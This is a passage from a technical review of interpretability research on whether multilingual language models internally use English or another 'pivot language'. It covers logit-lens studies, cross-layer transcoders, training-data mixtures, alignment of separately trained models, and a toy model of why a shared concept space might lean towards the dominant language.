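The researchers then replaced these parts one at a time. They changed the operation, so that the model gave a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, or changed "small" to "hot", or changed the language of the answer. Each replacement worked without disturbing the other parts, much as the language changed without the concept in the "limone" result. However, some replacements required about four times the normal level of activation, and a model in that state may not behave as it would on ordinary text.

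These results favour shared concepts, but Lindsey and colleagues also found that English acts as the default. The shared features for largeness have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relies more on additional features that represent a particular word in that language.

If other models are built in a similar way, this would explain two of the earlier findings. The logit lens measures how strongly a hidden state is connected to each word in the vocabulary, so it would show the English word first, before the features for the output language take effect. Mixing Dutch and English states weakens the signal for Dutch, which would explain why the answers tend to be in English. In both cases, the bias towards English would come from how concepts connect to words, and the concepts themselves could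 still be the same for all languages.

The studies seem to contradict each other on the effect of model size, but they measured different things. Lindsey and colleagues found a larger share of language-neutral features in Haiku than in smaller models, whereas Schut and colleagues think that small models share more across languages. A large model could have both more shared features and better connections from those features to French or Chinese words, in which case the lens would show less English.

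Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) offers a method that could test for a lexical pivot more directly. It uses the Jacobian lens to find "unspoken words" in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are words that the model is ready to output but that appear neither in its input nor as its next token. The paper's introductory examples include an image of a face, faulty code and a protein sequence, but no prompt in a language other than English.

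The same method can swap two words inside a hidden state without changing anything else. Given a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", a researcher could look for "large" or "grand" among the unspoken words, then swap the English "large" for another English word, such as "cold", and see whether the French answer changes. If it did, the English word would be part of the computation.

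Such a test would have to account for a possible bias in the lens, which averages over prompts that resemble the model's training text. If most of these prompts are in English, French words will rarely be probable outputs, and the lens will underestimate the model's tendency to output "grand". Averaging over French prompts instead would show how much this matters.

### Does one account fit all the results?

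The best candidate explanation is that models use shared concepts that lean towards English. This accounts for the swaps, the averages and the features in Claude, and is consistent with the English words in the lens. It can also accommodate the function words, since much of what determines "du" or "le" is French grammar rather than a concept that other languages share.

The success of English steering vectors is the result that a bias toward English in the model's output connections can't easily explain. The desired output was Dutch or Mandarin, so stronger connections to English words should have been a hindrance, if anything. The English vector must contain something useful that the Dutch one lacks.

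The concepts themselves may be closer to English, as Schut and colleagues believe, or the English vectors may simply be more accurate. Models learn from far more English text and split English words into fewer tokens. In this study, Llama-3.1 needs an average of 1.39 tokens for an English word and 2.09 for a Dutch one. If the model's Dutch representations are noisier, a vector from Dutch sentences would be a worse estimate of the same shared direction. Noise is probably not the full explanation, because adding language vectors could make the vectors for a topic more similar, so part of the difference between them does depend on language.

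Other studies don't find the same advantage for English. In the semantic hub study, vectors from Spanish and Chinese words worked about as well as English ones. In EuroLLM, averaged states that excluded English worked at least as well as English states for Chinese and Russian answers. But the studies used different models. EuroLLM-1.7B is far smaller than those in the steering study, and its developers deliberately trained it on many languages.

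A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could average the steering vectors from several languages other than English and compare the result with the English vector in the same model. If the Dutch vector does worse only because it is noisy, the average should work about as well as the English vector. If the English vector still works better, the concepts in that model probably do lie closer to English.

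## Which language becomes the pivot?

The dominant-language hypothesis predicts that the pivot changes with a model's main training language. Baichuan-2, whose middle layers lean towards Chinese, fits this prediction, and so does BLOOM, which has no clear pivot. But Baichuan-2's developers haven't disclosed how much of its training text was Chinese, so a better test needs models whose mix of training languages is known.

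### Japanese in the middle layers

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each:

- **Llama-2** learned mainly from English, with only 0.1% Japanese.
- **Swallow** is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English.
- **LLM-jp** learned from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

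The researchers used the translation, repetition and cloze tasks from the original Llama-2 study, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so they chose words that the two languages write differently, such as 原則 and 原则 for "principle". Many of these words take more than one token. To score a whole word at a given layer, the researchers multiplied the logit lens's probabilities for its tokens:

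P( word | layer ) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the correct first token, and so on.

When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English and Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's decoded mainly to Japanese, with almost no English when it copied a Japanese word or filled in a blank in a Japanese sentence. LLM-jp evidently doesn't need English to work in Japanese. These two tasks are weak evidence about a pivot, though, because the prompt and the answer are both in Japanese, so a model that stayed in the language of the prompt would give the same result.

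Tasks in French and Chinese are a better test because Japanese is neither the input nor the output. Llama-2 used English as the pivot for both and showed almost no Japanese. Swallow showed both English and Japanese, with English stronger. LLM-jp, which was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, also had both as pivots. Japanese was well ahead when the answer was in Chinese, and English was ahead when it was in French, so the stronger pivot was the one closer to the language of the answer.

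The one exception was Swallow's translation between French and Chinese, where Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but they had no way to check.

"Closer" might also just mean "spelled more alike". Japanese 原則 and Chinese 原则 have the same first character, so a middle layer that already favors the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese one. French "principe" and English "principle" have the same problem. Spelling can't explain every case, because in a later example LLM-jp translated the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备, and its middle layers decoded to the Japanese 準備, which differs in both characters. Averages for such pairs alone would be useful.

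### Adapted models keep much of their English

In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they tested one model adapted from an English-dominant model and one trained from scratch on a mix of English and that language. They gave each model cloze tasks in the language it specialised in.

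Most of the adapted models still relied mainly on English in their middle layers, although their specialised language also appeared. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on their specialised language. The French model Lucie sometimes gave English words a higher probability, which the researchers attribute to words that exist in both French and English.

The adapted models' reliance on English makes sense given all the text they were trained on. Swallow's extra 100 billion tokens came on top of Llama-2's 2 trillion, and across both stages about 86% of the text was English and about 4% was Japanese. Yet Japanese is far more visible in Swallow than in Llama-2, so recent training may have more influence than its share of the total suggests. Swallow also has a larger vocabulary, which complicates the comparison.

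Share of training data alone doesn't seem to determine the pivot in models trained from scratch either. The researchers found that such models mainly use their specialised language, and Lucie is the only exception they mention. This suggests that the Arabic model Jais mainly used Arabic for Arabic prompts, although its training text was 59.0% English and 29.4% Arabic. The evidence from Jais is weak, because Arabic was both the input and the output language, and the researchers could not check the quality of the Arabic words, which GPT-4 had translated.

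Zhong and colleagues found that both the source and target languages matter in translation tasks. In the models trained from scratch, the pivot closer to the source language became probable first, then the pivot closer to the target, and finally the target language. They call this a "Probabilistic Cascade". For French to Chinese in LLM-jp, the expected order would be English, Japanese, Chinese. But these probabilities are averages over many prompts, and they would look the same if some prompts went through English in the earlier layers and others through Japanese in the later ones, with no single prompt going through both.

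The pivot language sometimes came with facts from the wrong country. The researchers asked, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, as in the United States, and the correct "four", for April, appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp didn't show this shift from "nine" to "four". Translating the correct answer into English would still give "four", so in this example the middle layers leaned towards American facts as well as English words.

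### Several related languages in Aya-23

A model trained on many languages might have more than two pivots. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* examines the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere built to handle 23 languages. The model's original training text was multilingual and balanced, but the exact mix isn't public. The paper compares it with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training tokens were only about 8% multilingual, and with a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese.

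Researchers ran 54 translation tasks across 13 languages and measured the area under each language's probability curve. This area is large if a language is probable at many layers.

In English-to-Chinese translation, layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23 showed several languages at once, including Japanese. Llama 3.1 showed mostly English until the last layers, while the Chinese-adapted model showed Chinese at most layers. Neither result is evidence of a pivot, because English is the source language and Chinese is the target. Japanese is neither, so it could be a pivot, but the researchers acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese words in their data probably still share tokens. For example, the words for "heart", 心臓 in Japanese and 心脏 in Chinese, begin with the same character.

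The researchers report that, across all 54 tasks, Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, although they name only seven. The language of the answer influenced the middle layers more than the language of the question did, making a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with seven for the language of the question. That agrees with what Zhong and colleagues found in LLM-jp.

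Even in Aya-23, however, English remained the most probable language. Balanced training seems to have reduced its role and let related languages appear beside it, without replacing it as the main pivot. Consistent with this, Aya-23 had the lowest rate of routing through English in the sentence-level study by Schut and colleagues.

*LinguaMap* (2026) found a similar contrast between models when it applied the logit lens to exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but not Chinese. Qwen's middle layers showed a bias towards English, while BLOOM's did not.

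### Changing only the English share

Llama-2, LLM-jp and Aya-23 differ in much besides their language mix, including vocabulary and amount of training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* offers the best-controlled comparison because its researchers trained their own models, varying the share of English while keeping the design the same.

The main models were GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, trained on web text. English made up 20% (an equal share for all five languages), 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the rest was divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. At 90% English, each of the other four had only 2.5%, or a little under 90 million tokens. Another model was trained without English, on 25% each of the other languages. The researchers also trained four smaller models, with four layers,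 on translated children's stories.

All the models used the same vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, which the researchers built from equal amounts of text in the five languages. The vocabulary therefore did not change with the English share.

To see what the models had in common, the researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token position separately. The transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate these feed-forward networks using features that are mostly inactive, so that each active feature is easier to interpret. It works in two steps:

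z_j = ReLU( W_j h_j + b_j )

m_k = Σ D_{j→k} z_j + c_k, summed over all layers j up to k

First, the encoder W_j turns h_j, the input to layer j's feed-forward network, into a list of features z_j, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. Then the decoders D add up the contributions of features from layer k and all earlier layers to estimate m_k, the output of layer k's feed-forward network. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, with a penalty for active features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature found in layer 3 can contribute directly to layer 8, which makes its influence easier to trace.

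The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of activity from each language, then measured how multilingual each feature f was. If p(ℓ) is the share of language ℓ among the text sequences on which the feature is active, the score is

H(f) = −Σ p(ℓ) · log p(ℓ) / log 5

A feature active only on French text scores 0, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1. A feature active equally often in French and German, but in none of the other languages, scores 0.43.

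The average score, weighted by how often each feature is active, was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The pattern was the same at every English share from 20% to 90%. The model without English had an almost identical curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This is strong evidence that a shared concept space doesn't need English or even a dominant language.

The four-layer models were an exception, with similar scores at all layers. The researchers suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a certain size. Their smaller models also learned from a different kind of text, so depth isn't the only possible explanation.

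We can't tell from the experiment whether the *pivot* follows the English share. The researchers use "pivot language" to mean the shared space, and their score measures only whether a feature is active in several languages. A feature for "small" active in all five languages would score 1 even if its strongest connection were to the English word, as Lindsey and colleagues found for shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The score can also be high for features that respond to digits or punctuation, which have little to do with shared meaning.

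The researchers have released their models, so someone could test this directly and fairly easily by applying the logit lens to all the 12-layer ones. If the share of training text determines the pivot, English words should become less probable in the middle layers as English falls from 90% to 20% of the text. If they remained just as probable at 20%, something else about English would have to be responsible.

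### What did change with more English?

A larger share of English in the training data did change how well the other languages used the shared features. In one test, models had to give the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, the languages that failed lacked a group of features connecting men and women. For Arabic, this group was missing at 90% and 70% English but present at 50%. When the researchers added the missing features to the model's hidden states, the model answered correctly in Arabic.

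More English also meant less Arabic, because the total amount of text stayed the same. Arabic made up 2.5% of the text in the first model and 12.5% in the one with 50% English. The failures may therefore come from too little Arabic rather than too much English.

The paper also reports that the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew. The researchers interpret this as convergence on English, but the figures are hard to reconcile with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language. A feature could then be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences were in each language. Very few features should meet that condition, so the 77% overlap must have been calculated some other way,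 and it's safer not to draw conclusions from it.

### Could the vocabulary or the writing system be responsible?

The languages with the most training text usually also have the most words in a model's vocabulary, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two. In Zhong's Japanese comparison, Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and LLM-jp 96,867, and Llama-2 represents many Japanese characters as several bytes. When token probabilities are multiplied, a Japanese word made of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.125, while a single-token word with the same probability scores 0.5. Some of the extra Japanese in Swallow and LLM-jp may therefore come from their larger vocabularies.

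The transcoder study used the same balanced vocabulary throughout, which rules this out as an explanation for its results. Arabic words were still split into more tokens, with an average of 1.97 per word compared with 1.53 for English, and 89% of the Arabic tokens had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The first few layers used part of their capacity to reassemble Arabic words, but Arabic still joined the shared space in the same layers as the other languages.

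Even in the model whose training text was 20% each language, English prompts activated the relevant features more strongly than prompts in the other languages did. The transcoder study attributes part of this advantage to tokenization. If that's right, a language could become more prominent inside a model because its words are easier to tokenize, even if it has no more training text than the others.

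The writing system could matter in another way. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes write a word in Roman letters internally before producing it in another script. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi as दरवाज़ा, pronounced "darwaza", the logit lens sometimes showed pieces such as "aza" between layers 20 and 29. These pieces are Hindi, even though they use the same letters as English.

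The researchers looked for such romanized forms in the last ten layers, counting a piece if the lens gave it a probability above 0.1. In Gemma-2-9B, they found them in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. The forms appeared in at most about 1% of cases at any layer when the model produced the first token of a word, but in up to about 20% at the last token in most of these languages. Most pivot experiments cover only the first token, so they would have missed almost all of these forms.

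Romanized forms don't replace English as the pivot. In the same study, English words appeared in the middle layers and persisted until the target language replaced them in the last few. Saji and colleagues therefore describe romanization as a bridge between shared concepts and the final script. One weakness in the evidence for this bridge is that, at the last token, any ending of the romanized word counts as a match, and a one- or two-letter ending could appear for unrelated reasons.

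The Chinese results make it unlikely that the "flower" result comes from a general bias toward Roman letters. If Llama-2 had such a bias, we might expect to see "hua", the romanized form of 花, as well as the English word. But Saji and colleagues didn't find romanized forms in Chinese, the language in which Wendler and colleagues found some of the clearest evidence of an English pivot. This is only indirect evidence, because neither romanization test used exactly the original prompts.

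The script of the input also seems to matter little once the model has processed a word. Saji and colleagues copied hidden states from prompts in Hindi script into a translation from Malayalam to Italian, then did the same with romanized Hindi, and the effects on the output were almost identical. When the model had to write in a language with a non-Roman script, however, the romanized answer appeared one or two layers earlier than the answer in its own script. Tokenization may explain this. *RomanSetu* (2024) found that romanizing text reduced memory use by a factor of two to four, presumably because models split romanized words into fewer tokens.

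The Aya-23 study gives no clear answer about scripts. It mixed words from other languages into French or Chinese sentences and measured how many neurons the mixtures shared. By one method, the French-based mixtures shared slightly more neurons, even in the model adapted to Chinese. By another, applied only to Aya-23, the Chinese-based mixtures shared an average of about 332 of 1,000 selected neurons, compared with 138 for the French-based ones.

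### Another meaning of "pivot"

Research on training data uses "pivot" in a different sense. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) define a pivot as a language with a lot of training text that helps a model learn other languages. They measured prediction errors and benchmark scores, not hidden states, so their results don't show which language appears in the middle layers.

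One experiment used models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on Slavic languages and on languages in Cyrillic script. The pivot was English, Russian or an equal mixture of the two. English and Russian worked about equally well when the pivot made up no more than half of the training text, even though Russian is related to the Slavic languages and uses the Cyrillic script. Russian was slightly better from 60% onwards, when the other languages had little text of their own. The mixture gave the lowest error overall.

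The transcoder study increased the share of English and reduced every other language at the same time. Foroutan and colleagues also tested these changes separately. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, errors in the other languages began to grow once English took up more than about 40%. When the researchers instead kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, the errors hardly changed, even when English reached 60% of the total. This supports the suspicion that the Arabic failures came from too little Arabic training data.

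A language can therefore be a pivot in one sense without being one in the other. English text could improve a model's Ukrainian through shared features that aren't biased towards English words, or English words could appear in the middle layers of a model whose Ukrainian gained nothing from English text. The models in this study would be useful for checking how often the two senses coincide, since the share of English in their training data ranges from 0% to 100%.

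### Results by model

In the table, "pivot" means an internal language. Most rows rely on the logit lens, but Bayazit and colleagues found that it often gives different results from a probe based on the position of hidden states. They also treated a pivot as meaningful only if one language had a probability of at least 60%, a stricter standard than the other studies used.

| Model | Training mix | Pivot found | Method |
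|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English | English | Logit lens |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese, with English usually stronger | Logit lens |
| LLM-jp (2024 version) | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese for Chinese answers, English for French answers | Logit lens |
| Baichuan-2 | Mainly English and Chinese, shares undisclosed | Chinese when reading English | Logit lens, scored by typical language of each token |
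| BLOOM | About 30% English, many other languages | None clear | Logit lens |
| Qwen | Not fully disclosed | English; Chinese not tested | Logit lens |
| Aya-23-8B | Balanced across many languages, exact mix not public | English strongest, with some related languages | Logit lens |
| Apertus-8B | Highly multilingual, measured here only by ability | Little English | Logit lens and mixture probe |
| GPT-2-style models | 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English | Shared features; preferred language not tested | Cross-layer transcoder |
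| GPT-2-style model without English | 25% each of German, French, Arabic and Chinese | Shared features; preferred language not tested | Cross-layer transcoder |

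## Why would next-token training produce a pivot language?

Next-token training teaches a model to predict Chinese words after Chinese text and French words after French text. It never directly compares the two languages, so it isn't obvious why "fleur" and "花" should end up with similar hidden states, or why those states should be close to "flower". The first question is why a model shares representations between languages at all, and the second is why the shared representations are closer to one language than to others. Researchers have tested several explanations for the sharing by removing a suspected cause and training a new model, but the evidence on what causes this closeness is much less direct.

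### Possible causes of sharing

Papers on the subject propose five main causes:

- Capacity is limited. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and it needs fewer of them to store what it knows about flowers once than to store it again for every language.
- Languages share parameters. The same layers process all of them, so whatever a layer learns from English text also affects French.
- Languages have similar structure. In any language, words for flowers tend to appear near words for gardens.
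- Some tokens overlap. Names such as "Paris" look the same in many languages and could act as fixed points that help the other words line up.
- Training text contains incidental parallel data, meaning translations that nobody included on purpose. A model that has just read a French sentence can predict its English translation more easily if it represents the two alike.

These causes can work together. Limited capacity, for instance, encourages sharing only if the languages have something in common to store.

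### What happens when a cause is removed?

The first careful tests, from 2019 and 2020, used small encoders of the same type as mBERT, which had been found to transfer skills between languages even though its developers had not given it translations in training. In a typical test, researchers train a model on a task in English and then measure its accuracy on the same task in another language.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed token overlap in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by inventing "Fake-English". They shifted the code number of every character in English text by a large constant, which left the grammar and meaning intact but made every token unfamiliar. They then trained models on two languages at a time and had them judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task where guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

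| Target language | Transfer from English | Transfer from Fake-English | Transfer from Fake-English, words heavily shuffled in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Token overlap made very little difference on this task, while word order mattered much more. Shuffling words also makes each language harder to learn by itself, so not all of the drop in accuracy is a failure of transfer. Accuracy still stayed above chance, so the models could align the languages partly from which words occur together. Word frequency alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to 34–36% when K and colleagues replaced the target-language text with random words at their natural frequencies.

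Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested the effect of sharing parameters between languages. They trained eight-layer models on English and either French, Russian or Chinese, giving each language its own copy of some layers. On the same inference task, separating the bottom three layers lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points, and separating the bottom six lowered it by 22.6. When the word vectors were separated as well, accuracy for Chinese fell to 34.4%, about the level of guessing. Removing all shared tokens from an otherwise ordinary model lowered accuracy by only about one point.

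The researchers conclude that shared parameters matter most. The size of the effect is a little uncertain because the task training adjusted only the shared layers, so a model with just two shared layers had less capacity to learn the task. But the effect is so much larger than that of token overlap that the conclusion seems safe.

### Does a model share because it lacks room?

Wu, Conneau and colleagues hypothesize that models align texts with similar meanings to save capacity. Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested this in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* by training a tiny encoder, with 64-dimensional hidden states, on an easy-to-read English New Testament and a Fake-English copy of it. They scored the alignment between the two languages from 0 to 1 by averaging how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence was its counterpart in the other language.

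| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| Separate position vectors in a much larger model | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for the two languages | 0.25 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

Position vectors record where each word stands in the sentence, so they normally give the two languages something in common even when no words match. When the languages shared these vectors, a much larger model still shared nearly as much between languages as the small one, and it found the right sentence in its eighth layer 97% of the time, the same rate as before. Sharing disappeared only when the researchers both enlarged the model and separated the position vectors. Spare capacity seems to allow a model to keep its languages apart, but not to force it to.

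Other results also suggest that parameter count is a poor predictor of sharing. When K and colleagues increased their model from 133 to 283 million parameters, the accuracy gap between Fake-English and Russian hardly changed, from 13.3 to 14.2 points. Their smallest models transferred worse, even though they had the least capacity to represent each language separately. Lindsey and colleagues found a larger share of language-neutral features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in smaller models. Capacity could still matter relative to the amount of training text, and Claude was trained on far more than a New Testament. But this is largely untested in models of that size.

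Reversing the word order has a striking effect, given that reversed Fake-English has the same words, frequencies and neighbouring pairs as English. Dufter and Schütze suspect that the position vectors cause this. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on the length of the sentence. Llama-2 encodes relative positions instead, so the effect may be weaker there. The effect was also weaker when Dufter and Schütze trained a larger encoder on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi. Reversing the German lowered English-to-German transfer from 57% to 41% and left transfer to Hindi about the same.

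### Do translations in the training text explain it?

None of these experiments rules out help from stray translations in ordinary web text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such translations in the 780 billion tokens used to train Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model. They split the text into passages and searched for ones that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence and its translation. These passages provided more than 30 million translated sentence pairs.

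The researchers then trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without these passages. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases match a reference translation. On translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, removing the passages lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1. An 8-billion-parameter model's score dropped only from 24.0 to 22.2, or from 30.4 to 27.4 when the prompt included five example translations.

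Incidental translations help a model to translate, especially a small one. This doesn't show whether they cause shared representations, because a model could represent two sentences alike and still fail to translate one into the other when prompted. Removing the translations may have hurt the models partly by giving them less practice at following a sentence with its translation. Few of the translations had explicit labels such as "French:", which researchers use to request a translation. Briakou and colleagues counted only about 4,300 such labels, including variants like "Français:".

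*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* measures the representations themselves in four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text, depending on the model. To keep the topics comparable, the training text for models with fewer pairs also included sentences from the same collection without their translations next to them.

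All four models ended up with about the same amount of sharing. One measure, the correlation between English and Finnish hidden states after allowing for any linear difference between the languages, peaked at about 0.7 in every model, far above its level in an untrained model. Translation pairs slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond mainly to one language. By a fairly loose threshold, the model without translation pairs had 4,666 neurons specific to Finnish, and the model with 5% translation pairs had 4,531.

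This is good evidence that a model doesn't need deliberate translation data to develop a shared space. It doesn't show that a model could develop one without any translations, since the 0% model's web text probably contained some by accident, as PaLM's did. The evidence also covers only one language pair, although English and Finnish are unrelated, which should make sharing harder.

The same study found that even an untrained model gave translations a higher cosine similarity than unrelated sentences, presumably because a sentence and its translation often share tokens from the same names. Some of the similarity that researchers find between translations could therefore exist before training. Shared tokens may also help learning get started. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev et al., 2026) found that the first word pairs a model translates correctly are the ones that share tokens.

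The low score of 0.25 in the Bible experiment doesn't contradict the Finnish results, because the two studies changed different things. Dufter and Schütze changed whether the two languages covered the same content, without ever showing their model a sentence beside its translation. The two halves of a 228,000-word text share little content. In a larger corpus, the same topics come up in every language. When Wu, Conneau and colleagues took English from Wikipedia and the other language from general web pages, accuracy on the inference task fell by only 1.4 points.

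### Models that never met

If similar structure is an important cause, two models each trained on a single language should develop similar representations, even if they share no parameters, tokens or training text. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found signs of this in separate encoders for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) concludes that monolingual representations are already similar and that sharing parameters aligns them.

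*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* extends the test to models that predict the next token. The main experiments use nine models with 125 million parameters each, and each model is trained on one language. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text, so contamination probably can't explain much.

The researchers first ran translated sentences through two models and compared the results with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y contain the two models' vectors for the same sentences, with the mean subtracted, then

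CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where each norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement in both models, and rotating either arrangement doesn't change it. In the last layer, it averaged 0.78 over all 36 language pairs for matching sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairing. Related languages were more alike, with 0.82 for English and German against 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. The similarity also grew steadily with the amount of training text.

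CKA shows that two arrangements match, but not how to get from one to the other. Suppose an English model represents cats as (1, 0) and taxes as (0, 1), while a German model represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These are invented numbers. Each English vector is at right angles to its German counterpart, so their cosine is 0, but a quarter-turn maps both English vectors exactly onto the German ones. To find the best rotation for real models, the researchers solved

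minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W allows rotations and mirror images but no stretching, so W can't change distances or angles within the English arrangement. Each layer and language pair had its own W, fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences. In the last layer, the nearest neighbour of a rotated sentence was its correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps did worse, at about 81%, which suggests that the two arrangements have nearly the same shape.

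The rotation also carries information that the receiving model can use. The researchers prompted an English model about the capital of one country and a German model about the capital of another. They rotated the English model's hidden states for the first country and copied them over the German model's states for the second. This made the first country's capital more probable in the German model in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for states from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. The rotated states had lower success rates for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the lowest being 66%.

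The paper overstates this by saying it flips the German model's prediction. Its measure counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even if the old answer stays ahead. The researchers also chose the starting layer that worked best for each language. Still, it's impressive that the rotation works at all, since it came from whole sentences and was never fitted to questions about capitals.

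### What is left for joint training to explain?

Similar geometry evidently doesn't require joint training. But the researchers needed thousands of translated sentences to find each rotation. A jointly trained model isn't given any rotations, so it must learn the same orientation for every language on its own.

Next-token training could plausibly produce a pivot language because different languages share the model's parameters. Suppose a layer has learned from English text to map a country to its capital. It can do the same in German only if the vectors for German country names point in roughly the same directions as those for the English names. Otherwise, the layer has to learn the mapping again. Aligning the languages would therefore reduce prediction errors in German with little extra learning, and next-token training favours changes that reduce errors.

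This would also explain the Bible experiments. A model trained only on reversed English would presumably arrange meanings much as a model of normal English does, so the two arrangements should still have the same shape. The model probably failed to align them, and shared position vectors seem to help with alignment by providing fixed points. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because Dufter and Schütze didn't train separate models on the two versions and try to rotate one model's representations into the other's.

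Joint training also improves the match. When Wu, Conneau and colleagues aligned their separate encoders after training, the aligned models transferred worse than jointly trained ones in most comparisons. English–French parsing was the exception.

Separately trained models can't explain a pivot, however, because each contains only one language, and a rotation from English to German works equally well in reverse. Something in joint training must make one language the pivot.

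### Why would the shared space lean towards English?

The simplest explanation is that English has more training text than any other language, so it has the most influence on any representation it shares with them. The toy model below illustrates how this could work, though it doesn't describe a real transformer.

Suppose a model has a single vector c for a concept, whatever the language, and later layers have to move from c to the vector u_l for the word in language l. If long moves are costly, the best place for c is the one that keeps the average squared distance as small as possible:

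minimise Σ w_l · ‖c − u_l‖²

Here w_l is the share of language l in the training text, and the shares add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

2 Σ w_l (c − u_l) = 0, so c = Σ w_l u_l

The best c is the average of the words, weighted by how much text each language has. Now take two languages whose words lie 2 apart, with English making up a share w. The distance from c to the English word is 2(1 − w), and the distance to the other word is 2w. If the score of each word is minus its squared distance from c, the odds in favour of the English word are

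e^( 4w² − 4(1 − w)² ) = e^( 4(2w − 1) )

| English share | Distance to English word | Distance to other word | Odds for the English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 24.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | even |

If 90% of the training text is English, a logit lens applied to c would almost always show the English word, even in a translation from French to Chinese. But the toy model has no translation step and never selects an English word, so its pivot is semantic rather than lexical. It goes from a concept to a Chinese word, and the concept lies near English because that makes the moves shorter on average. This also fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude relies more on language-specific features to write French or Chinese than to write English.

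The toy model assumes that languages share a concept vector, so it can't explain why they share one. It also leaves out context, differences in meaning between languages, and changes to the word vectors during training. Its most questionable assumption is that long moves carry a penalty. If later layers could add any language-specific correction without penalty, c could lie anywhere, and there would be no reason for it to lie closer to one language than another.

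The exact odds mean little because they depend on the distance between the two words and on the loss. Halving that distance reduces the odds at 90% English from 24.5:1 to 2.2:1. If c contains no information about the language and we train it with the usual next-token loss instead of squared distance, the best prediction matches the languages' shares, which gives 9:1 at 90% English and 1.5:1 at 60%. English is then the model's best guess until it determines which language to write. This can't fully explain Llama-2, because Dumas and colleagues found that its smallest version determines the output language *before* the concept.

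Even in the toy model, c isn't always closest to the language with the most text. Suppose three words lie on a line, with English at 0, Spanish at 2 and Portuguese at 2.2, and English makes up 40% of the text and the other two 30% each. Then c is at 1.26, closer to the Spanish word than to the English one. A group of related languages could therefore jointly serve as the pivot.

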